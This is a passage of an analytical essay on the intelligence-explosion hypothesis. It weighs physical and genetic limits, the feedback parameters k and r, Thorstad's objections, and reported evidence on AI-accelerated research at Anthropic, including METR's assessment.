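of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which would allow nearly 10^22 erasures a second, ten million times Carlsmith's central figure for its operations.

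An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. This is about 240 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Practical limits come sooner, though. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary transistor chips could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars.

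These figures are little help in estimating how much minds can improve, because Landauer's limit applies to erasures and not to how well a program uses them. A good sorting program and a bad one face the same limit, but the bad one may take 50,000 times as many steps to sort a million items. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit. Physics therefore rules out infinite growth on a finite power supply, which hardly anyone defends, but it could allow a tenfold or a billionfold improvement.

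### Minds beyond the human range

Evidence for abilities that no present mind has must be indirect, but some of these abilities already exist in a minor form. DeepSeek's model can take in a million tokens at once, longer than *War and Peace*, though accepting that much text is easier than reasoning well about all of it. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, that were missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied examples and then solved more positions of the same kind than before, so people could learn at least some of the ideas.

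Differences between people also suggest that small changes to a brain of ordinary size can matter a great deal. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Yet some people make discoveries that almost no one else could. But differences in achievement exaggerate differences in ability. If a discovery takes ten steps and someone is 30% better at each, the advantages multiply and they will be nearly 14 times as productive. Luck, training and the habit of crediting whoever finishes first can widen the gap further.

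The physicist Stephen Hsu turned this into an argument about headroom in 2014. Thousands of genetic variants each seem to shift intelligence test scores slightly. Suppose there are N of them, each with a helpful and a less helpful version that are equally common, and their effects simply add up. The average person has N/2 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of √N/2. A person with all N would be N/2 above the average, which is

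(N/2) ÷ (√N/2) = √N

standard deviations. With 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations. The most extreme of all the people who have ever lived would be expected at about 6.7. Hsu concluded that an ideal combination might correspond to an IQ above 1,000.

Evolution left this much room for improvement because each variant's effect is tiny, most such small advantages disappear by chance, and new harmful mutations keep arriving. Even if selection had already made 90% of the versions in circulation helpful, the headroom in this model would still be 33 standard deviations, down from 100.

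In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom made a more modest calculation of how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation. They assumed that the predictable differences between such embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points above the family's average embryo, the best of 100 about 19, and the best of 1,000 about 24. A thousand embryos give only about twice the gain of ten because each extra independent draw adds less than the one before. Repeating a choice of one in ten over ten generations could add up to 130 points, because each round starts from the best embryo of the previous one. Actual prediction is far less accurate than they assumed. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a likely gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available.

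Hsu's argument depends heavily on the assumption that genetic effects add. Family studies find that most genetic variation behaves additively, but the people in them are all fairly near the average, and the data cover less than a tenth of the distance over which Hsu extrapolates. Two changes that each multiply performance by 1.01 would together multiply it by 1.0201, which no study could distinguish from the 1.02 that addition gives. Ten thousand small changes might produce a brain far better than the sum of their effects would predict, or one that doesn't work.

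Breeding shows that selection can push a trait well beyond its original range, but also that doing so can cause harm. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the old strain weighed 905 grams and the new one 4,202. Fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. Pushing a brain as far might cause epilepsy or severe mental illness, although within the normal range the genetic variants that raise test scores are linked to some disorders and protect against others.

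The genetic evidence makes it likely that better human brains are possible and that many small steps lead towards them, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much better they could be. It also covers only designs close to the human brain, whereas the designs close to a language model are programs with different faults.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

An IQ of 1,000 may not mean anything. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score mainly shows a person's rank among other people. Nobody could check a score of 1,000, because no one has ever come close to it.

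Thorstad cites several sceptics who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that it applies to machines. He accepts the idea for the sake of argument, but questions attempts to put numbers on it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who claims this has to explain what the number means and why another increase of that size would bring godlike powers.

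People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and one statistical factor, called g, captures much of this pattern. Supporters of the view that intelligence is a single quantity can cite this as evidence, but g describes differences between people, and the abilities behind it needn't come from one adjustable thing inside a mind. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a random sample of many independent elements. On that account, raising intelligence means improving many separate things, and some may reach their limits sooner than others.

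Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is useful for ranking models but, like IQ, can't show that one is twice as intelligent as another.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By that standard, a model that needs 2,000 times as many words as a child and still learns worse grammar is unintelligent, however much it knows. The definition makes it clearer what room for improvement means, but a system's efficiency still depends on which skills are chosen.

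These doubts count strongly against claims that some future system will be a thousand times more intelligent than a person. They count less against a large gain if that means being far ahead of the best experts in most intellectual work, which can be checked field by field. Researchers could find that a system had improved a great deal in mathematics and engineering, a little in weather forecasting and not at all in noughts and crosses, without having to combine the results into a single score.

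## Whether better AI would speed up the search for better AI

Evolution did not speed up when it produced cleverer animals. Human genes mutate no more usefully than those of mice, and humans take far longer to reproduce. AI research could speed up, because a system that is good at research can propose better trials and help build an even better successor. Good's chain of machines depends on this feedback.

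AI already does some of the work of developing better AI. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training slightly, and developers use language models to write training data for newer models. Claude writes over 80% of the code that goes into the systems of its developer, Anthropic, according to a company figure that Chen and colleagues cite. But the share of code that an AI writes is a poor measure of research speed, because researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe systems that improve against a fixed outside test while people check the outcome. The most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what the companies publish.

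### A chain reaction and its threshold

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Physicists write k for the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is 0.9, one split leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the reaction dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, splits, counting the first. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod until k reached about 1.0006, and the pile's activity then doubled roughly every two minutes.

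For AI, k would be the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement makes possible. An AI with a k of 0.9 would multiply its developers' progress by ten, but progress would slow to a stop if they stopped working. With a k slightly above 1, progress would continue without them. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up research therefore doesn't show that AI progress can sustain itself.

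Nobody can measure k directly, because improvements don't come in equal units. Economists instead compare how much research people do with how much the technology improves. Forethought's 2025 report takes this approach and illustrates it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month on a computer of fixed size. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

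The quantity r captures this condition. (It is unrelated to the r that stood for trials per year in the formula N/(r × e).) It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far:

software quality ∝ (total research)^r.

Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's useful output as running twice as many copies would.

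Suppose that AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, software that is twice as good does twice as much research a month, and r never changes. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and the AI gets through that research twice as fast. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research and 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. (The time needed to double the total research, as opposed to the software, changes by factors of 0.87 and 1.23.)

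| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | Under 3 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. Software can't become infinitely good, so r has to fall at some point. Forethought expects it to fall as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware can do, but doesn't know how soon.

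Progress that slows down can still be fast. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times better. Forethought likens this, very roughly, to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined, but starting from an AI that could already do all of AI research. The difference between slowing and accelerating progress would not be obvious at first, since three doublings take 4.2 months at r = 0.7 and 2.7 months at r = 1.2.

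The starting speed matters as much as r. Forethought estimates that the doubling time of software was about six months in 2025, and guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The computers that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and later perhaps many millions. But the first AI able to do all of this research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

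### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress, even though people rather than AI did that research. Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the growing number of researchers in several fields, and Forethought added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 |
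| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and reward from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1 even in the field that Forethought considers most relevant. The last estimate is a ratio of two growth rates. Each year, typical algorithms became 28% more efficient, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Few of those people worked on those algorithms, and Forethought warns readers not to rely on this estimate.

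Forethought raises its estimate of r for language models because these figures leave out some sources of progress. Combining better training methods with better tools and faster ways of running a model might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and a lower figure for either would bring r much closer to 1.

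### Experiments need computers

A more serious weakness of the historical estimates is that they come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

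Forethought gives several replies. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Many AI researchers working together could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and analyse the results more thoroughly. They could also concentrate on improving prompts and tools, which doesn't require long training runs.

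Experiments that need less compute help the search most when the model being tested stays the same size. If a better method lets a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can test ideas on such a model. But a company that uses the saved compute to train a larger model can still run only a few experiments at full size. Small models are also an imperfect guide to large ones, since some gains grow with scale and others shrink.

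Each increase in computing power may also have helped by letting researchers try methods that had been useless at smaller scales, which gave them a fresh supply of easy discoveries. With fixed hardware, that supply would end. This worry is more serious because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from changes whose benefits appear at large scale. Forethought lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, which leaves open whether progress would speed up. But companies are unlikely to stop buying chips, so the fixed-hardware case probably understates what they could achieve.

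Training also takes time. If each generation of AI needs months of training before it can help with the next, progress can't double every few days. But developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a method that is 30 times as efficient lets them train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the later runs together would take one month. This would require a 30-fold gain in efficiency in every generation, which is a strong assumption. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay runaway progress rather than prevent it.

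People can also delay research on purpose. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from the partisan news site Freedom Bunker. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants the US Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would set a minimum time between generations, so the intervals could not keep shrinking as they do in the model at r = 1.2.

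### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence and that progress may be rapid for a while. But he argues that no one has given good reason to expect acceleration to last until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He says such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and a past trend isn't enough. For example, world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

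He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. An AI may be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, which would help a little, but it would still be left with the harder ideas to find.

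However, r can be above 1 even if each doubling takes more research than the last, as long as the increase is less than twofold. Chip research, another of Thorstad's examples, is well within that limit. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in research effort, which is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the kind of chip used in AI. Research productivity can therefore fall for decades while r stays far above 1. AI research might still turn out to be more like drug research than chip research.

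A high r didn't cause runaway progress in chips, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much chip research. Thorstad similarly argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In the models, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, but twice as many AI researchers might get only 1.6 times as much done if they duplicate one another's work. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take about 10% longer than the last, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Estimates of r based on counts of human researchers already allow for some duplication, since people duplicate work too. Copies of one model might do so more often, because they tend to have the same ideas.

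Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up might be the computation needed for experiments or the judgement researchers need to recognise which results matter. A tenfold increase in speed would still be very large by the standards of any past technology. Bottlenecks are therefore a much stronger objection to endless acceleration than to a decade of progress in one year.

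Thorstad also examines a well-known argument for an intelligence explosion, in which Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by pointing to Alan Turing, who was far better at designing computers than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design computers as the same thing, although many people as intelligent as Turing couldn't have done his work.

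The other argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says an AI's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. In his example, the AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that the example assumes computer capacity had been doubling every 18 months with no increase in research effort. But research effort had grown, as the 18-fold increase in chip researchers shows. Thorstad also denies that intelligence doubled whenever capacity did.

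Thorstad's objection defeats Bostrom's example but not the weaker claim that r is above 1. Bostrom assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but in the economists' model progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder modest advances on current knowledge. His case is therefore weaker against a gain like the one from ape to human than against an explosion through many orders of magnitude.

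### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Since 2025, AI companies have published figures, most of them self-reported, that give more direct evidence on these ideas than the history of chips or chess. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model has to speed up code for training a small language model as much as possible. Anthropic reports that a model from May 2025 made the code about three times faster, and a model from April 2026 made it about 52 times faster. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

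This is a large speedup on a real part of AI research, but the task can be scored exactly and quickly, and its starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic's engineers have already optimised the code that trains Claude, so the same model could not make that code 52 times faster.

Another measure covers a wider range of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each,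 and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The figures are good evidence that people delegate more of the work than they used to, but they don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result. A rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean research became 26 times faster. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them all above it at about the same time. Anthropic's models also rated their own contribution, and they may share a bias about what counts as leading.

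Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

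### An outside look at the speed of progress

METR later gained much more access, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After considering other evidence, METR again estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

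METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, but METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computation used for training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. If progress rose from one unit a year to two, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have added 0.8 units, or 40% of current progress, to whatever it contributed before.

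Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Bottlenecks could explain why such a large gain might only double the pace of progress. If half of all research work became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, research as a whole would become 1.8 times as fast. Staff may also have overestimated their gains.

The estimate of 80% is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed but not what it was. The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to measure and only one company's models.

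More importantly, a doubled pace doesn't show whether k or r is above 1. A tool that permanently doubled the speed of research would make the line of scores twice as steep once, and the line would then stay straight, whereas self-sustaining feedback would keep making it steeper. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but the data so far show one clear change in slope, which fits both cases.

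### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it sees or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two and that it had not met the threshold.

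In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the unpublished version of Anthropic's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

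On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who quotes the filing, says the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. So the August finding no longer describes the company's position, but Anthropic has not shown that AI has already caused a sustained doubling or published the forecasts behind its decision.

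Even this threshold is far from a system that improves itself without people. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but stressed that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that METR found AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

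Two other independent checks found limits. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits the pattern that automated search systems do best when a program can score their work. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was real but not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which in Yudkowsky's terms means that k is still below 1.

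### Why forecasts differ

Surveys of AI researchers show no consensus about what would happen after machines reach the human level. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people within two years of matching them, and the median answer was 10%. Yet over half the respondents gave a probability above 40% to a weaker claim, that AI doing research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Thorstad notes that a 2022 survey found similar results.

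Forecasts of when machines will reach that level differ by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. OpenAI aims to have an AI that can advance AI research by March 2028. After METR's assessment came out, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Amodei says only that it may be possible in the near future. These forecasts concern different achievements, and an AI could automate research at a software company long before machines could do every physical job.

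People who expect a rapid take-off tend to think better models will take over the remaining human tasks one by one, as they took over much of the coding. Sceptics expect the last tasks to be the hardest, because there is no quick way to test whether a research question is good and experiments will still need computers. The past year fits both views, since AI did much more of the work while people kept setting the direction. A second doubling in the pace of progress, without faster growth in computing power or staff, would be much better evidence of feedback than a single one.
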